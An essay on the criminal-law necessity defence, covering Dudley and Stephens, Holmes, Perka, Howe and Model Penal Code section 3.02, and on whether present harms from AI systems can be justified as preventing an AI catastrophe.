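# The Necessity Defence and the Case for Accepting Present AI Harms to Prevent Catastrophe

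## What the necessity defence is and how it enters the AI dispute

Necessity is a defence in criminal law in which the accused admits to doing something the law forbids but claims that it averted a greater harm. Judges in England, Canada and the United States have long argued about how far the defence should extend, and they have mostly refused it to people who killed someone innocent. People use the same reasoning in arguments about artificial intelligence, usually without calling it necessity.

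AI systems, and the work of making them, already injure identifiable people. For instance, police have arrested the wrong man because of a false match from face-recognition software. In this report, such injuries are called present AI harm. AI might also one day cause mass death or human extinction, which is called an AI catastrophe here. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna give priority to present harms. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat predictions of extinction as another kind of hype, which draws attention away from surveillance, worse jobs and the unpaid use of other people's work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give priority to preventing catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI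 everywhere and to be ready to enforce the halt with weapons. They are therefore willing to accept harm to prevent a catastrophe, though the harm would come from states and not from AI.

Few people openly call for accepting present AI harms to prevent a catastrophe. Arguments that imply we should accept them are more common. The simplest uses expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred thousand saves 80,000 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. Most of the injuries AI causes today look small next to that figure. Another argument is that if careful companies slow down to spare people harm, careless ones will reach the dangerous systems first, so the careful ones should press on and accept the damage.

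Much of the dispute between the two camps is about how to divide attention and money, and necessity has little bearing on that. A regulator who spends her budget on preventing catastrophe and none of it on faulty welfare software has neglected somebody, perhaps wrongly, but she has not injured one person to rescue others. The harder claim, that someone may inflict an injury or knowingly go on inflicting it because of what it prevents, is a necessity claim.

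### The elements of the defence

A walker caught in a blizzard forces the door of an empty cabin, lights the stove and eats food from the cupboard. She has broken in and taken someone else's property, but hardly anyone would want to punish her. Thomas Morawetz's encyclopedia entry *Justification* gives a similar case, a hiker who shelters from an ice storm in a vacant house, and also describes a driver who runs a stop light because her passenger urgently needs a doctor. The walker satisfies every element that courts and statutes usually require for the necessity defence. Changing her case one fact at a time shows what each element does.

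A person who damages a cabin door to save a life may have a necessity defence, but one who burns the cabin down to dry her clothes does not, because the harm averted must generally outweigh the harm done. The required margin varies by jurisdiction. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states adopted in part, requires only that the harm averted be greater. New York requires that it clearly outweigh the harm done, the strictest formula that Tiffany and Anderson (1975), in *Legislating the Necessity Defense in Criminal Law*, found among the state codes of their day. In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada required only that the harms be of comparable gravity. The accused's own ranking of the harms does not settle the question. Morawetz imagines the captain of a sinking ship who saves a cargo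 of valuable paintings and lets the passengers drown. The captain has no defence even if he sincerely values the paintings more. In many jurisdictions, according to the criminal law text at Open Textbooks, no harm ranks above the loss of a life. Where that rule holds, someone who kills to prevent an AI catastrophe cannot rely on the size of the catastrophe, although size is the strongest part of the argument for causing lesser injuries.

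The danger must also be imminent. The walker is freezing now, but a forecast of snow for Friday would not have justified breaking in on Monday. The judges in *Latimer* required disaster to be "on the verge of transpiring and virtually certain to occur", so a merely foreseeable or likely danger was not enough. Tiffany and Anderson thought that courts misread the requirement when they considered only how soon the harm would occur. On their account, imminence concerns how probable the harm is and whether any lawful way of preventing it remains. They cite a Missouri commentary on which a harm six hours away can still qualify if waiting would not provide a better option.

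The imminence requirement makes the law differ from expected-value reasoning. In an expected-value calculation, halving the probability of a catastrophe and doubling the number of lives at stake leaves the result unchanged. A court that insists on imminence treats probability as a threshold, below which a danger does not count however many lives it threatens. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might hope to meet that threshold, but would still have to show that the danger was near and that they had reasonable grounds for believing in it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one per cent cannot meet it, and the expected-value argument relies most on the number of lives when the probability is that low.

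It is less clear whether the gate makes moral sense. A one per cent chance of losing everybody seems worth some sacrifice, and people insure their houses against much smaller chances. The reply is that without a gate anyone could defend anything by naming a big enough disaster. In a 1971 English case about homeless families who had moved into empty council houses, Lord Justice Edmund Davies warned that necessity could easily become "simply a mask for anarchy". The judges in *Latimer* repeated his words.

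The walker would lose her defence if there were a lit ranger's hut fifty yards from the cabin, because she would have a legal alternative. Robert Latimer's necessity defence failed partly on this point. His twelve-year-old daughter Tracy had severe cerebral palsy and was in great pain, and when he learned that her doctors wanted to operate again, he killed her with exhaust gas from his truck. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the trial judge had been right to keep necessity from the jury. The operation did not threaten Tracy's life, better pain relief was available, and Latimer could have struggled on or let an institution care for her. The judges added that an accused person need not have exhausted every imaginable alternative, but must have had no reasonable lawful one. A company that says it has to keep building dangerous systems has a simple lawful alternative, which is to stop. The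 company would answer that stopping averts nothing while its rivals carry on, which shifts the argument to causation.

Breaking into the cabin keeps the walker alive, but that would not justify her breaking into a second cabin that had no roof and could not shelter her. In *United States v. Simpson*, a 1972 case that Tiffany and Anderson discuss, the accused had burned draft board records and argued that the war in Southeast Asia was a greater evil. The court required a direct causal relationship between the act and avoiding the harm, one that a person could reasonably expect, and thought it unreasonable to suppose that burning files would end American involvement. The Canadian law professor Donald Galloway is a little more generous in *Necessity as a Justification*, where he argues that a failed attempt can still qualify if success was a realistic possibility beforehand.

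Someone reasoning by expected value could have argued in Simpson's defence that the fire might have shortened the war by an expected minute, and that a minute less of war would save lives. The case for accepting present AI harm to prevent catastrophe often relies on similar reasoning. One product release or data set changes the outcome, if at all, by an amount nobody can measure, and the argument depends on counting that tiny amount because the stakes are so large.

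Suppose next that the walker had ignored a storm warning. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly or negligently brings about the emergency loses the defence against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict. Morawetz gives the example of a driver who knows that his brakes are bad, swerves to miss a pedestrian and goes through a shop window. He was right to swerve but is still liable for the window. New York's rule is stricter and requires that the emergency arise through no fault of the person who pleads the defence. This limit is a serious problem for AI companies, because some of those who warn of catastrophe are building the systems that might cause it. They could say that the danger would exist without them, which would make them more like the walker than the driver. How far that is true is a factual question about the industry, and a company's own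 word should count for little in answering it.

The last element concerns the legislature. If parliament had considered freezing walkers and decided that certain cabins must stay locked anyway, because rescue teams rely on the stores inside, a court would have to convict a walker who broke into one. Morawetz explains that courts generally refuse the defence when lawmakers foresaw the claim and rejected it, or when the weighing of harms is itself politically controversial. A government that goes to war has decided that fighting is the lesser evil, and protesters cannot ask a court to decide the opposite. New York also expressly bars pleas that rest only on the morality or advisability of the statute. This element is an early obstacle for anyone who thinks lawmakers have been reckless in leaving AI companies free to build what they like.

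### Justification and excuse

The walker goes free, but the reason still needs explaining. Galloway starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between two ways of defending someone accused of wrongdoing. A defender can offer a justification, arguing that the act was right, sensible, or at least permissible, or an excuse, granting that the act was wrong but denying that the person deserves full blame for it.

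The clearest statement of necessity as an excuse is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Perka v. The Queen* (1984). A crew was smuggling marijuana by sea from Colombia to Alaska when the ship developed mechanical trouble in bad weather. They made for the Canadian coast and ran aground, and the captain, afraid that the ship would capsize, ordered them to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged them with importing the drug into Canada, where they had never meant to take it. A jury acquitted them, but the appeal court ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court agreed, partly because the trial judge had not asked the jury to consider whether the crew had a reasonable legal alternative. The Court did not treat their smuggling as a bar to the defence.

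Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, considered a starker version of the cabin case, in which a lost alpinist breaks in because he is about to freeze to death. Dickson accepted that the alpinist could physically have refrained, but said that realistically his act was "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts". He still considered the act wrong, but wrote that for someone in that position, "Praise is indeed not bestowed, but pardon is".

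Dickson refused to go further and call the act justified, because Parliament had not recognised necessity as a justification and he did not think judges should second-guess the policies behind criminal prohibitions. He also thought no legal system could entitle people to break the law whenever they believed it conflicted with some higher value. Justice Bertha Wilson wrote separately in *Perka v The Queen* and left room for a justification, but only where the accused broke the law to discharge another legal duty.

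Galloway thinks Dickson got the alpinist wrong. He argues that we acquit the alpinist because he rightly values his life above a door, not because he obeyed an instinct, since the law expects people to master many of their instincts. The problem is clearer with an alpinist who is in no danger and breaks in to fetch help for someone else. On Dickson's account he must show that he could not help it, and a person who could not help it deserves no praise. Galloway also finds it odd to require that the act be both the only realistic option and the better of two options. His objection has force, and *Latimer* did not resolve it. *Necessity and Death* observes that the Canadian courts class the defence as an excuse but make it depend on proportionality, a test suited to a justification.

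American lawyers mostly treat necessity as a justification rather than an excuse. Morawetz describes the person who acts from necessity as making the best choice available, one that the law has reason to encourage. On his account, anyone who helps with a justified act goes free too, whereas excuses are personal, so someone who helps a person acting under threats may still be guilty.

The choice between these two accounts matters a great deal for the AI question. Someone who argues that present AI harm is acceptable because it makes catastrophe less likely wants to say, in advance, that anyone in the same position may cause it. An excuse cannot establish this, because it concedes that the act was wrong and rests on what an emergency does to one person's power to choose. A board that approves a product launch after three meetings is not acting on instinct, and neither is an official who drafts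 a licensing rule. Even if the board had an excuse, it would not cover the engineers and investors who help. If Dickson was right that necessity only ever excuses, the cases in which the plea succeeded show at most that people who break the law in terror deserve mercy, and they give no support to accepting present AI harm to prevent catastrophe.

### Who would plead it

Three kinds of people might plead necessity over AI, and the elements of the defence apply differently to each. A developer would plead it after breaking a safety law or injuring someone with a product it knew to be unsafe, arguing that falling behind would leave the field to worse companies. The harm is present AI harm in the full sense, and the people harmed get no say. The plea's weak points are that the developer helped create the danger and could lawfully have stopped.

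A government is in a different position because it can usually change the law before it acts. If a statute authorises officials in advance to do a certain harm, they need no defence afterwards and do not have to meet the emergency requirements. But they also cannot explain the harm by pointing to an emergency, since they had time to look for alternatives and chose, in general terms, who would bear it. Necessity in the strict sense still applies to officials who act without such a statute.

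A protester would plead necessity after trespassing or blocking a doorway to stop AI development, as the defendants did in the 2026 Kaufmyn trial over a blockade of OpenAI's offices. The harm in such cases is small and falls mainly on a company's property or business, so proportionality is the easiest requirement for the protester to meet. The hardest are showing that there was no legal alternative and that the protest could be expected to avert the harm. Tiffany and Anderson called the defence generically unsuited to civil disobedience, because the protester tries to avert a harm only indirectly, by changing a political decision.

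The developer and the protester would both cite the same catastrophe, the developer to excuse continuing the work and the protester to excuse obstructing it. Because the number of lives at risk is the same in both pleas, distinguishing them requires evidence about how each act changes the probability of catastrophe. In the expected-value argument, that is usually the figure people have the least evidence for.

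### From a legal rule to a moral conclusion

A court's refusal to acquit does not prove that the accused did something morally wrong, because some limits on the defence exist for reasons unrelated to the merits of the act. Courts want to deter people who would abuse the defence, and they have to work with what can be proved. Dickson's worry about second-guessing Parliament is about the proper role of judges, so it gives a legislator no reason either to permit a harm or to forbid it.

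An acquittal is just as hard to interpret. According to a summary of *Perka* reproduced in a Nova Scotia judgment, once the accused brings enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A jury may therefore acquit someone who did have a lawful way out, because the Crown could not prove it. Morawetz suggests treating necessity as a rule for courts judging past acts, not as a guide for people deciding what to do. He thinks this answers the objection that people will choose the lesser evil badly. It also means that a court may decline to punish someone to whom it would never have given permission, and the argument about AI depends on permission.

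The reported cases are also not a fair sample of choices between evils. Tiffany and Anderson attribute the scarcity of cases partly to police and prosecutors, who screen out most of the clear ones, such as the walker in the cabin, before they reach a judge. The people who do end up in court have done something a prosecutor found hard to forgive, so anyone who reads only the judgments will think the law is stricter than it is.

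The cases can test whether someone's judgments are consistent. A person who would pardon the alpinist but convict the man who burned the draft files needs to explain the difference, and his explanation should apply to AI as well. The legal rules help with this to the extent that the reasons behind them are moral. The own-fault limit carries over fairly well, because it seems unfair, in court or out of it, to make strangers suffer for a danger one has created. The imminence requirement carries over in part. Some of its strictness comes from the difficulty of proving a distant danger to a jury, and a moral argument doesn't need that part. But a danger that is years away also leaves time to find a course that injures nobody, and anyone who proposes to injure people now has to explain why that time won't help.

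## Killing the cabin boy: Dudley and Stephens (1884)

On 5 July 1884 a storm wrecked an English yacht, the *Mignonette*, about 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. Her crew of four escaped in an open boat. They were three seamen, Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens and a man named Brooks, and a seventeen-year-old boy, Richard Parker. They had two one-pound tins of turnips and no water. On the fourth day they caught a small turtle, which lasted until the twelfth, and after that they ate nothing. They drank what rain they could catch in their oilskin capes.

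The rest of the story comes from the special verdict in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, in which the jurors set out the facts and left the judges to decide whether they amounted to murder. On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested to Brooks that somebody should die to save the others. They meant Parker, and Brooks objected. On 24 July Dudley proposed drawing lots, but Brooks refused, nobody put the idea to Parker, and they drew none. Dudley and Stephens then spoke of their families, and Dudley proposed killing the boy if no ship had appeared by morning. When morning came without a ship, Parker was lying in the bottom of the boat, ill from drinking sea water and too weak to resist. Stephens agreed to the killing, but Brooks did not. Dudley said a prayer, told Parker that his time had come, and put a knife into his throat. All three men fed on the body. On the fourth day after the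 killing, a passing ship picked them up.

Most of the jurors' findings favoured the accused. They found that without Parker's body the men would probably have died within those four days, and that Parker would probably have died before them. They also found that there was no sail in sight, no reasonable prospect of help, and no appreciable chance of saving anyone except by killing someone for the others to eat. But they added that, if somebody had to die, there was "no greater necessity for killing the boy" than any of the three men. On 9 December 1884 Lord Chief Justice Coleridge, speaking for a court of five judges, found Dudley and Stephens guilty of wilful murder and sentenced them to death. The Crown commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment.

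Few defendants who plead necessity have stronger facts than Dudley and Stephens had. They were close to death, the jurors could see no lawful way for them to survive, and killing one person kept three alive. Someone who defends present AI harm as necessary to prevent an AI catastrophe usually has to justify a much smaller harm, but has weaker evidence that the danger is close, that there is no lawful alternative, and that the harm will prevent the catastrophe.

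### Coleridge's reasons

Much of the judgment discusses what earlier writers had said about necessity. Francis Bacon had written that a drowning man may push another off a plank that will hold only one of them. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, had written that a man threatened with death unless he kills an innocent bystander ought to die himself, though he may kill the person threatening him. Coleridge sided with Hale, and took him to mean that a private person may kill from necessity only in self-defence. That settled the question of English authority for Coleridge, but judging whether the rule is a good one requires looking at the four other reasons he gave.

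One was that the men had acted from temptation, which the law had never called necessity. Coleridge admitted that resisting would have been hard, and that judges often lay down rules they could not keep themselves. But we call a desire a temptation when we already think that a person should resist it, so calling it temptation assumes what the court had to decide. J. C. Smith, an English criminal lawyer, made a similar complaint in his 1988 lectures, *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*. Coleridge had said that compassion for the criminal must not change the definition of the crime. Smith replied that this begs the question when the court has yet to decide whether the accused is a criminal.

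A comparison with self-defence shows the same weakness. A court will acquit a man who shoots an attacker, though he may be just as frightened as Dudley was. Parker, unlike the attacker, was threatening nobody. Coleridge's point about temptation therefore depends on Parker's innocence.

Smith also noticed that Coleridge mentioned justification and excuse together, and apparently thought the men had neither defence unless the killing was justified. Coleridge never asked separately whether they had done wrong but should be excused, the question Justice Dickson would ask about the freezing alpinist a century later. He left mercy to the Crown, which reduced the men's sentence to six months.

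Coleridge's next reason was that preserving one's life is generally a duty, but sacrificing it may be a higher one. His examples were soldiers in war, a captain's duty to his crew, and the crew's duty to the passengers. All of these people have special roles, and Coleridge did not explain why three seamen owed the same duty to a fourth. The rule required Dudley only to refrain from killing Parker, not to die for him, and Parker would probably have died first. Coleridge's talk of heroic sacrifice makes the rule sound more demanding than it was, although Dudley would probably have died if he had obeyed it.

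Lord Coleridge then asked who was to judge this sort of necessity, and how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives. The plea, he said, leaves that judgment to the man who stands to profit by it. The question about measurement is easier to answer than he supposed, at least at first. If every life counts the same, three lives outweigh one, so Dudley did not have to show that Parker's life was worth less than his own. A measure of worth becomes necessary only when someone must choose which of the four will die.

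The question of who judges also has an answer, because the court, not the accused, decides whether a defence succeeds. A jury examined the sailors' belief that they would otherwise starve, and agreed with it. That check comes too late for the victim, though, and it works only where a jury can establish the facts. The jurors at Exeter knew when the rescue ship had come and could estimate how long starving men survive. Coleridge's objection is stronger against an AI developer than it was against Dudley, because it is hard to imagine a jury finding with similar confidence that a particular product launch had prevented a catastrophe. If no catastrophe came, the developer would credit the launch, its critics would say there had never been much danger, and the evidence would fit both explanations.

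However, we should not adopt everything Lord Coleridge said about uncertainty. He argued that a ship might have picked the men up the next day or might never have come, and that in either case the killing was "unnecessary and profitless". He left out that a ship came on the fourth day after the killing, when the men were probably alive only because they had eaten the boy. Smith adds that a court should ask how things looked to the people in the boat, and the jury had already answered that question. A precaution can be worth taking against a danger that may never arrive, so the uncertainty of an AI catastrophe does not by itself defeat the argument for accepting some harm to prevent it.

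Coleridge also questioned the choice of victim. The men had chosen "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting", and he asked whether it was more necessary to kill Parker than one of the grown men. On the jurors' finding it was not. Smith reports that Glanville Williams, another leading criminal lawyer, considered this the one satisfying reason in the judgment. It is the hardest to answer because it holds even if almost everything else in the sailors' case is accepted. Even if someone had to die, it does not follow that Parker had to. His inability to fight back made him easy to kill but was no reason to choose him. The jurors found no greater necessity for killing him even though they knew he was dying anyway, a point the English courts took up in 2000 in a case about conjoined twins.

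Mr Justice Grove, one of the five judges, sent Coleridge a further argument too late for the judgment, and the High Court's report, *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, prints it at the end. Grove wrote that if the men were justified in killing Parker, then if no ship had come, two of the three survivors would have been justified in killing the third, and the stronger of the last two in killing the weaker, so that three men might justifiably be killed to give the fourth a chance.

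Counting lives does not stop this sequence. At every stage, everybody starves if nobody kills, so each killing saves at least one person who would otherwise have died. The expected-value argument for accepting present AI harm is open to the same objection. If the chance of preventing a catastrophe outweighs one injury, it will probably outweigh the next one as well, and the thousandth. Anyone who uses the argument has to say where the injuries stop, and the size of the catastrophe does not determine that point.

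### The long-boat of the *William Brown*

If the problem was how the men chose Parker, a fair method might have solved it. An American judge had considered this forty-two years earlier in *United States v. Holmes*. In April 1841 the *William Brown*, sailing from Liverpool to Philadelphia, hit an iceberg about 250 miles from Newfoundland. *Homicide by Necessity* (Cohan, 2006) reports that the ship carried seventeen crew and sixty-five passengers. Nearly all the crew got into the two boats, and thirty-one passengers went down with the ship. The larger boat, the long-boat, held the first mate, eight seamen and thirty-two passengers, and it leaked from the moment they launched it.

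The following night, in heavy rain and a rising sea, the crew began throwing passengers out. They threw out fourteen men. Two women, apparently sisters of one of the men, jumped after him. The crew's rule was not to separate married couples or throw out women, and they threw out no crew members. The next morning, although the boat was no longer overloaded, they threw out two more men, who had hidden and were stiff with cold. A passing ship rescued the rest that day. Alexander Holmes, a seaman who had earlier gone back to the sinking ship to rescue a little girl, was the only crew member the authorities could find in Philadelphia, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter.

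Baldwin, a Supreme Court justice who presided at the trial, was more willing than Coleridge to allow that necessity might justify killing. He told the jury that two people who owe each other no special duty may struggle for the only means of safety, and that neither commits a crime by saving himself. But sailors owe passengers a special duty because they take on the dangers of the voyage and passengers do not. The captain and enough seamen to work the boat had to stay, or everybody would die. Any other sailors had no right to save themselves by sacrificing passengers.

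Baldwin said the choice among people in an equal position should be made by lot if there was time. He could think of no method "so consonant both to humanity and to justice". He allowed an exception for a danger so sudden that nobody could deliberate, but not where people had foreseen the disaster and had time to prepare. Holmes's lawyers asked who had ever heard of drawing lots at midnight in a sinking boat, but the mate had raised the idea with the captain that same morning, and the captain had told him to leave it to the last resort. The lawyers also argued that the crew had chosen more humanely than lots would have done, since they had kept families together, though this rule spared everybody who applied it.

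The jury took about sixteen hours to convict Holmes and recommended mercy. Baldwin sentenced him to six months' solitary confinement at hard labour and a fine of twenty dollars, although he could have imposed three years and a thousand dollars.

Cohan describes *Holmes* as the only English or American case to suggest that necessity might justify killing innocent people if the method of selection were fair. The suggestion was not part of the decision, because Holmes's crew had not drawn lots. Coleridge knew of the case and thought little of it. He said that Baldwin had wanted the people in the boat to vote by ballot, and called this a "somewhat strange ground", but Baldwin had said nothing about a vote.

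If one death was enough to keep the others alive until a ship came, drawing lots would have given each of the four a one-in-four chance of being killed, against near-certain death if they did nothing. Each of them, including Parker, therefore had a selfish reason to agree to a draw. Dudley instead chose Parker, who then bore the whole risk of being killed.

Drawing lots leaves some difficulties unresolved. Brooks refused to draw, and Cohan asks whether the others could have drawn for someone who objected, and whether the loser could have fought back. Baldwin thought the others could use force against a loser who resisted, but this is hard to reconcile with the common-law rule, which Cohan also notes, that consent is no defence to intentional killing. A fair draw removes the objection that the strong sacrificed the weak, but most courts have held that no one may kill an unwilling person who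 has done nothing wrong.

### Howe and the man on the ladder

The main test of the English rule came in 1987, in *R v Howe*. Men convicted of murder argued that they had killed under duress, because someone had threatened them to make them do it. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that duress is no defence to murder. Lord Hailsham regarded duress as a kind of necessity in which the danger comes from another person, and said that allowing the appeal would mean treating *Dudley and Stephens* as bad law, which he was not prepared to do. Lord Mackay asked whether the law should ever give anyone the right to choose that one innocent person be killed rather than another.

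Hailsham also argued that a man who kills to save himself cannot claim to have chosen the lesser evil, because his victim's life is worth at least as much as his own. This argument works when one life is weighed against another, but it doesn't address cases where one death saves three, as in the boat. The drafters of the Model Penal Code were more willing to consider the number of lives saved.

Smith attacked the rule with an example from the same year. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge, dozens of people were in the water near the foot of a rope ladder. A young man had frozen on it, from cold or fear, and nobody could get past. An army corporal shouted at him for ten minutes, then told someone to push him off. The young man fell into the water and, as far as anyone knows, was never seen again. The corporal and the others climbed to safety. As the judges had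 stated the law, this was murder if the young man drowned. Smith rejected a law that gave everyone there, including the man on the ladder, a duty to die. He thought that a prosecution would be outrageous and that most people would praise the corporal.

Hailsham replied to such criticism that he had known too many ordinary people behave heroically to accept a law that took protection away from the innocent victim and gave it to "the coward and poltroon". Smith answered that no one had proposed to protect cowards, since a jury would ask whether a person of ordinary courage would have given in to the threat, and that no one should face life imprisonment for failing to be a hero. The judges also offered the reassurance that prosecutors would not charge people who deserved leniency, and that the Home Secretary and the Parole Board could deal with any who were convicted. Smith found this unsatisfactory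 because it leaves a morally innocent person at the mercy of officials, and a murder conviction carries a mandatory life sentence.

The long-boat case supports a better reply to Smith. Holmes and his shipmates were sure the boat would sink unless they lightened it, and a ship arrived the next day. Cohan thinks everyone would probably have lived if the crew had waited. That may be too confident, since the boat might well have sunk in the night with forty-one people in it. But the two men who died in the morning died needlessly, and by then the crew had got used to thinking it was necessary to throw people out. A strict rule guards against that kind of mistake, but it also condemns the corporal, who had watched for ten minutes and made no identifiable mistake.

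Smith did not think that freeing the corporal required overruling *Dudley and Stephens*. The corporal had not chosen a victim, because the young man was already on the ladder, blocking the only way out, whereas Parker was not blocking anything. The best criticism of the judgment therefore does not refute the objection about choosing the victim, which Smith thought was perhaps the only good reason Coleridge had given.

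### Choosing who bears an AI harm

That objection also applies to AI. Suppose a developer sells the police a face-recognition system that it knows is unreliable, because it believes that the income will keep it ahead of more reckless rivals and that its lead makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Some innocent people will spend a night or longer in a cell. Even if both beliefs are true, we can still ask the question that the jurors answered about Parker, which is whether there is any greater necessity for these people to bear the harm than for anyone else, such as the developer's own staff. They never agreed to it, and the company that made the choice keeps the income.

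A company that decides where to sell a system, and how many errors to tolerate, also decides which groups of people its mistakes will harm. The developer might answer that it did not choose any of the victims. But the crew of the *William Brown* did not choose all their victims as individuals either. They followed a rule about categories of people, and the rule exempted the crew.

A more serious answer is that these people, unlike Parker, whose death could not benefit him, gain from the decision, because an extinction would kill them too. Whether the gain justifies the risk to each person depends on how the arrests are distributed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the release lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred thousand and causes a thousand wrongful arrests. If the arrests fell at random on all eight billion people, each would run a one in eight million risk of arrest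 in return for a risk of death lower by one in a hundred thousand. Almost anyone would accept that risk. If the arrests fell instead on a district of fifty thousand people, the total harm and benefit would be the same, but each resident would run a one in fifty risk for the same tiny benefit and would have good reason to refuse.

A developer cannot draw lots to decide who will be wrongfully arrested. It can, however, ask people before exposing them to the risk, expose its own staff on the same terms, or let someone who gains nothing from the release decide where the system is used. If it will do none of these, it is asking for the power Dudley claimed, to choose who is harmed.

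Baldwin's remarks about the crew give the developer its best argument from either case. He said that enough sailors to work the boat must be saved, even ahead of passengers, or everyone would drown. Companies that call themselves the careful ones make much the same claim, that the world needs them developing AI. But Baldwin also said that the person pleading necessity cannot be the one to decide whether it existed, because nobody may judge his own actions when other people's rights are at stake, least of all their lives. And the exception covered only as many sailors as the boat needed. A developer relying on this exception would have to show somebody else that the company was indispensable and that the particular harm helped keep it going.

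But most present AI harms are not killings, and neither Coleridge nor the judges in *Howe* ruled on lesser injuries. Coleridge did cite Hale's statement that a starving man who steals food is a thief, and argued that if hunger could not excuse theft, it could hardly excuse murder. Smith doubted that a modern jury would convict a starving mountaineer who took food from a hut. He also described two recent decisions in which the Court of Appeal had accepted a defence to reckless driving. In one, a driver had escaped from a gang by driving slowly along the pavement. In the other, a driver had driven off because he feared a fatal attack on his passenger. Where the harm is a false arrest or a lost job, *Dudley and Stephens* offers an argument about fairness but does not absolutely bar the defence.

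The rule concerns intentional killing, so a case can involve a death and still fall outside it. Cohan discusses *People v. Maher*, a 1992 New York case in which a driver sped away from a man he thought was reaching for a weapon, and struck and killed a pedestrian. The state's highest court held that he was entitled to have the jury consider necessity. A company whose faulty product kills a customer is closer to Maher than to Dudley, since it does not need the death and would prefer to avoid it. But Maher had only moments to decide, whereas a company that has measured its product's error rate knows in advance roughly how many people it will hurt.

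## The Model Penal Code's choice-of-evils rule and the counting of lives

The judges who convicted Dudley and Stephens refused to let saving three lives justify killing one. The American lawyers who drafted the Model Penal Code in the 1950s were willing to allow this under some conditions, and their general choice-of-evils rule makes no exception for killing. Glanville Williams, who found only one of Coleridge's reasons for the conviction satisfying, advised them on that part of the Code.

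The choice-of-evils rule is section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which includes a short explanatory note on it. Section 3.02 probably gives more support than any other part of the criminal law to the view that present AI harm can be worth accepting to prevent an AI catastrophe. How much support it gives depends on its exact wording and on how much of that wording the states kept.

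### Section 3.02, clause by clause

Subsection (1) justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid a harm or evil to himself or someone else, if three conditions hold. Under clause (a), the harm he is trying to avoid must be greater than the harm that the law he broke exists to prevent. He has no defence if the criminal law already contains an exception or defence for his specific situation (clause (b)), or if lawmakers plainly meant to rule his claim out (clause (c)).

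The rule's opening words concern the person's state of mind. *Slaughter of the Innocents* (Lyons 2013) describes an example from the Institute's official commentary, in which a pharmacist hands over a drug without a prescription, unaware that the patient needs it to live. The pharmacist has no defence, because he was not trying to avert anything. The person must also believe that the act is necessary, and not just that it might be "conducive" to reducing some evil, as the commentary puts it.

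Under clause (a), the defendant's own ranking of the harms does not count, as with Morawetz's captain who saved the paintings. The drafters did not settle whether the judge or the jury should rank the harms.

Hawaii's experience shows how clauses (b) and (c) work. The state enacted section 3.02 in 1972 almost unchanged, adding the word "imminent". Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* includes the statute, an official commentary and notes on later cases. On clause (b), an appeal court held in 1999 that a defendant was not entitled to have the jury consider choice of evils, because the state's self-defence rules already covered his situation. On clause (c), the commentary, like New York's statute, rules out the plea that a law is immoral or unwise.

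The own-fault limit in subsection (2) removes the defence only against charges of recklessness or negligence. It also covers a person who recklessly or negligently misjudges the need to act. *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), a textbook from Carolina Academic Press, gives the example of a man who recklessly starts a fire that threatens a number of homes, then purposely burns one person's property to save them. The purposeful burning is justifiable, but prosecutors can still charge him with a crime of recklessness for starting the fire. If his fault barred the defence entirely, his only lawful choice would be to watch the homes burn. By the same reasoning, an AI developer at fault for creating a danger could still plead necessity for a deliberate act that contained it.

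More surprisingly, someone who purposely injures people because he sincerely but recklessly overestimates the danger of an AI catastrophe seems to keep his defence against a charge of purposeful injury. He could be convicted only of an offence for which recklessness or negligence is enough. The Code therefore treats mistakes about facts much more leniently than mistakes about values.

### What the drafters left out

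The most important omission from section 3.02 is an imminence requirement. Section 3.04, on self-defence, allows force only when the person believes it "immediately necessary" on "the present occasion". The drafters put neither phrase into section 3.02, presumably on purpose, and *Understanding Criminal Law* treats the omission as a rejection of the common-law requirement.

Under the Code, the walker who breaks into a cabin on Monday because of snow expected on Friday loses because she can still walk home. If a landslide has closed the only way out, she may win even though the snow is four days away. The delay matters only as evidence about alternatives, which is close to how Tiffany and Anderson read imminence. A catastrophe ten years away could therefore count in principle, but a defendant relying on it would have to show that no lawful action in those ten years would avert it.

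The Code also sets no limit on where the danger comes from. The common-law defence covered only emergencies caused by natural forces, while the Code extends to dangers that other people create, and even to economic harm. This matters for AI because its dangers would not come from natural forces.

The harm must threaten the defendant himself or "another", and Hawaii's courts have read that word strictly. They held in 1980 that a dolphin is not "another", and in 2002 that an unborn child is not. The 2002 ruling relied on definitions in Hawaii's own code, so judges elsewhere need not follow it. If they did, a defendant pleading AI catastrophe could count the eight billion people now alive but not the generations who might come after them, who account for most of the expected value in some arguments for making the prevention of extinction the top priority.

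### The commentary on killing

Section 3.02 does not mention killing. The official commentary describes excluding it from the defence as "particularly unfortunate", because the law against killing exists to preserve life, and killing can sometimes preserve more life than it takes. In one of the commentary's examples, which Lyons sets out, someone breaches a dike to save a town, knowing that the water will drown the people on a farm. In another, a mountaineer is roped to a companion who has fallen over a precipice. He holds on as long as he can, then cuts the rope, which saves him and slightly hastens his companion's death. In a footnote, an invader threatens to kill everybody in a town unless the townspeople kill their mayor, who is hiding. According to the commentary, townspeople who obeyed would have "a substantial argument against criminal liability".

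They reasoned that every life has equal value, so a "numerical preponderance" of lives saved over lives lost should establish the justification. They conceded that not everyone agrees, but supposed that most people would accept a net saving of lives "if the choice among lives to be saved is not unfair". That condition is not in the section itself, and it brings back the objection that Dudley chose Parker because he was weak. They do not explain in the passage what makes a choice fair.

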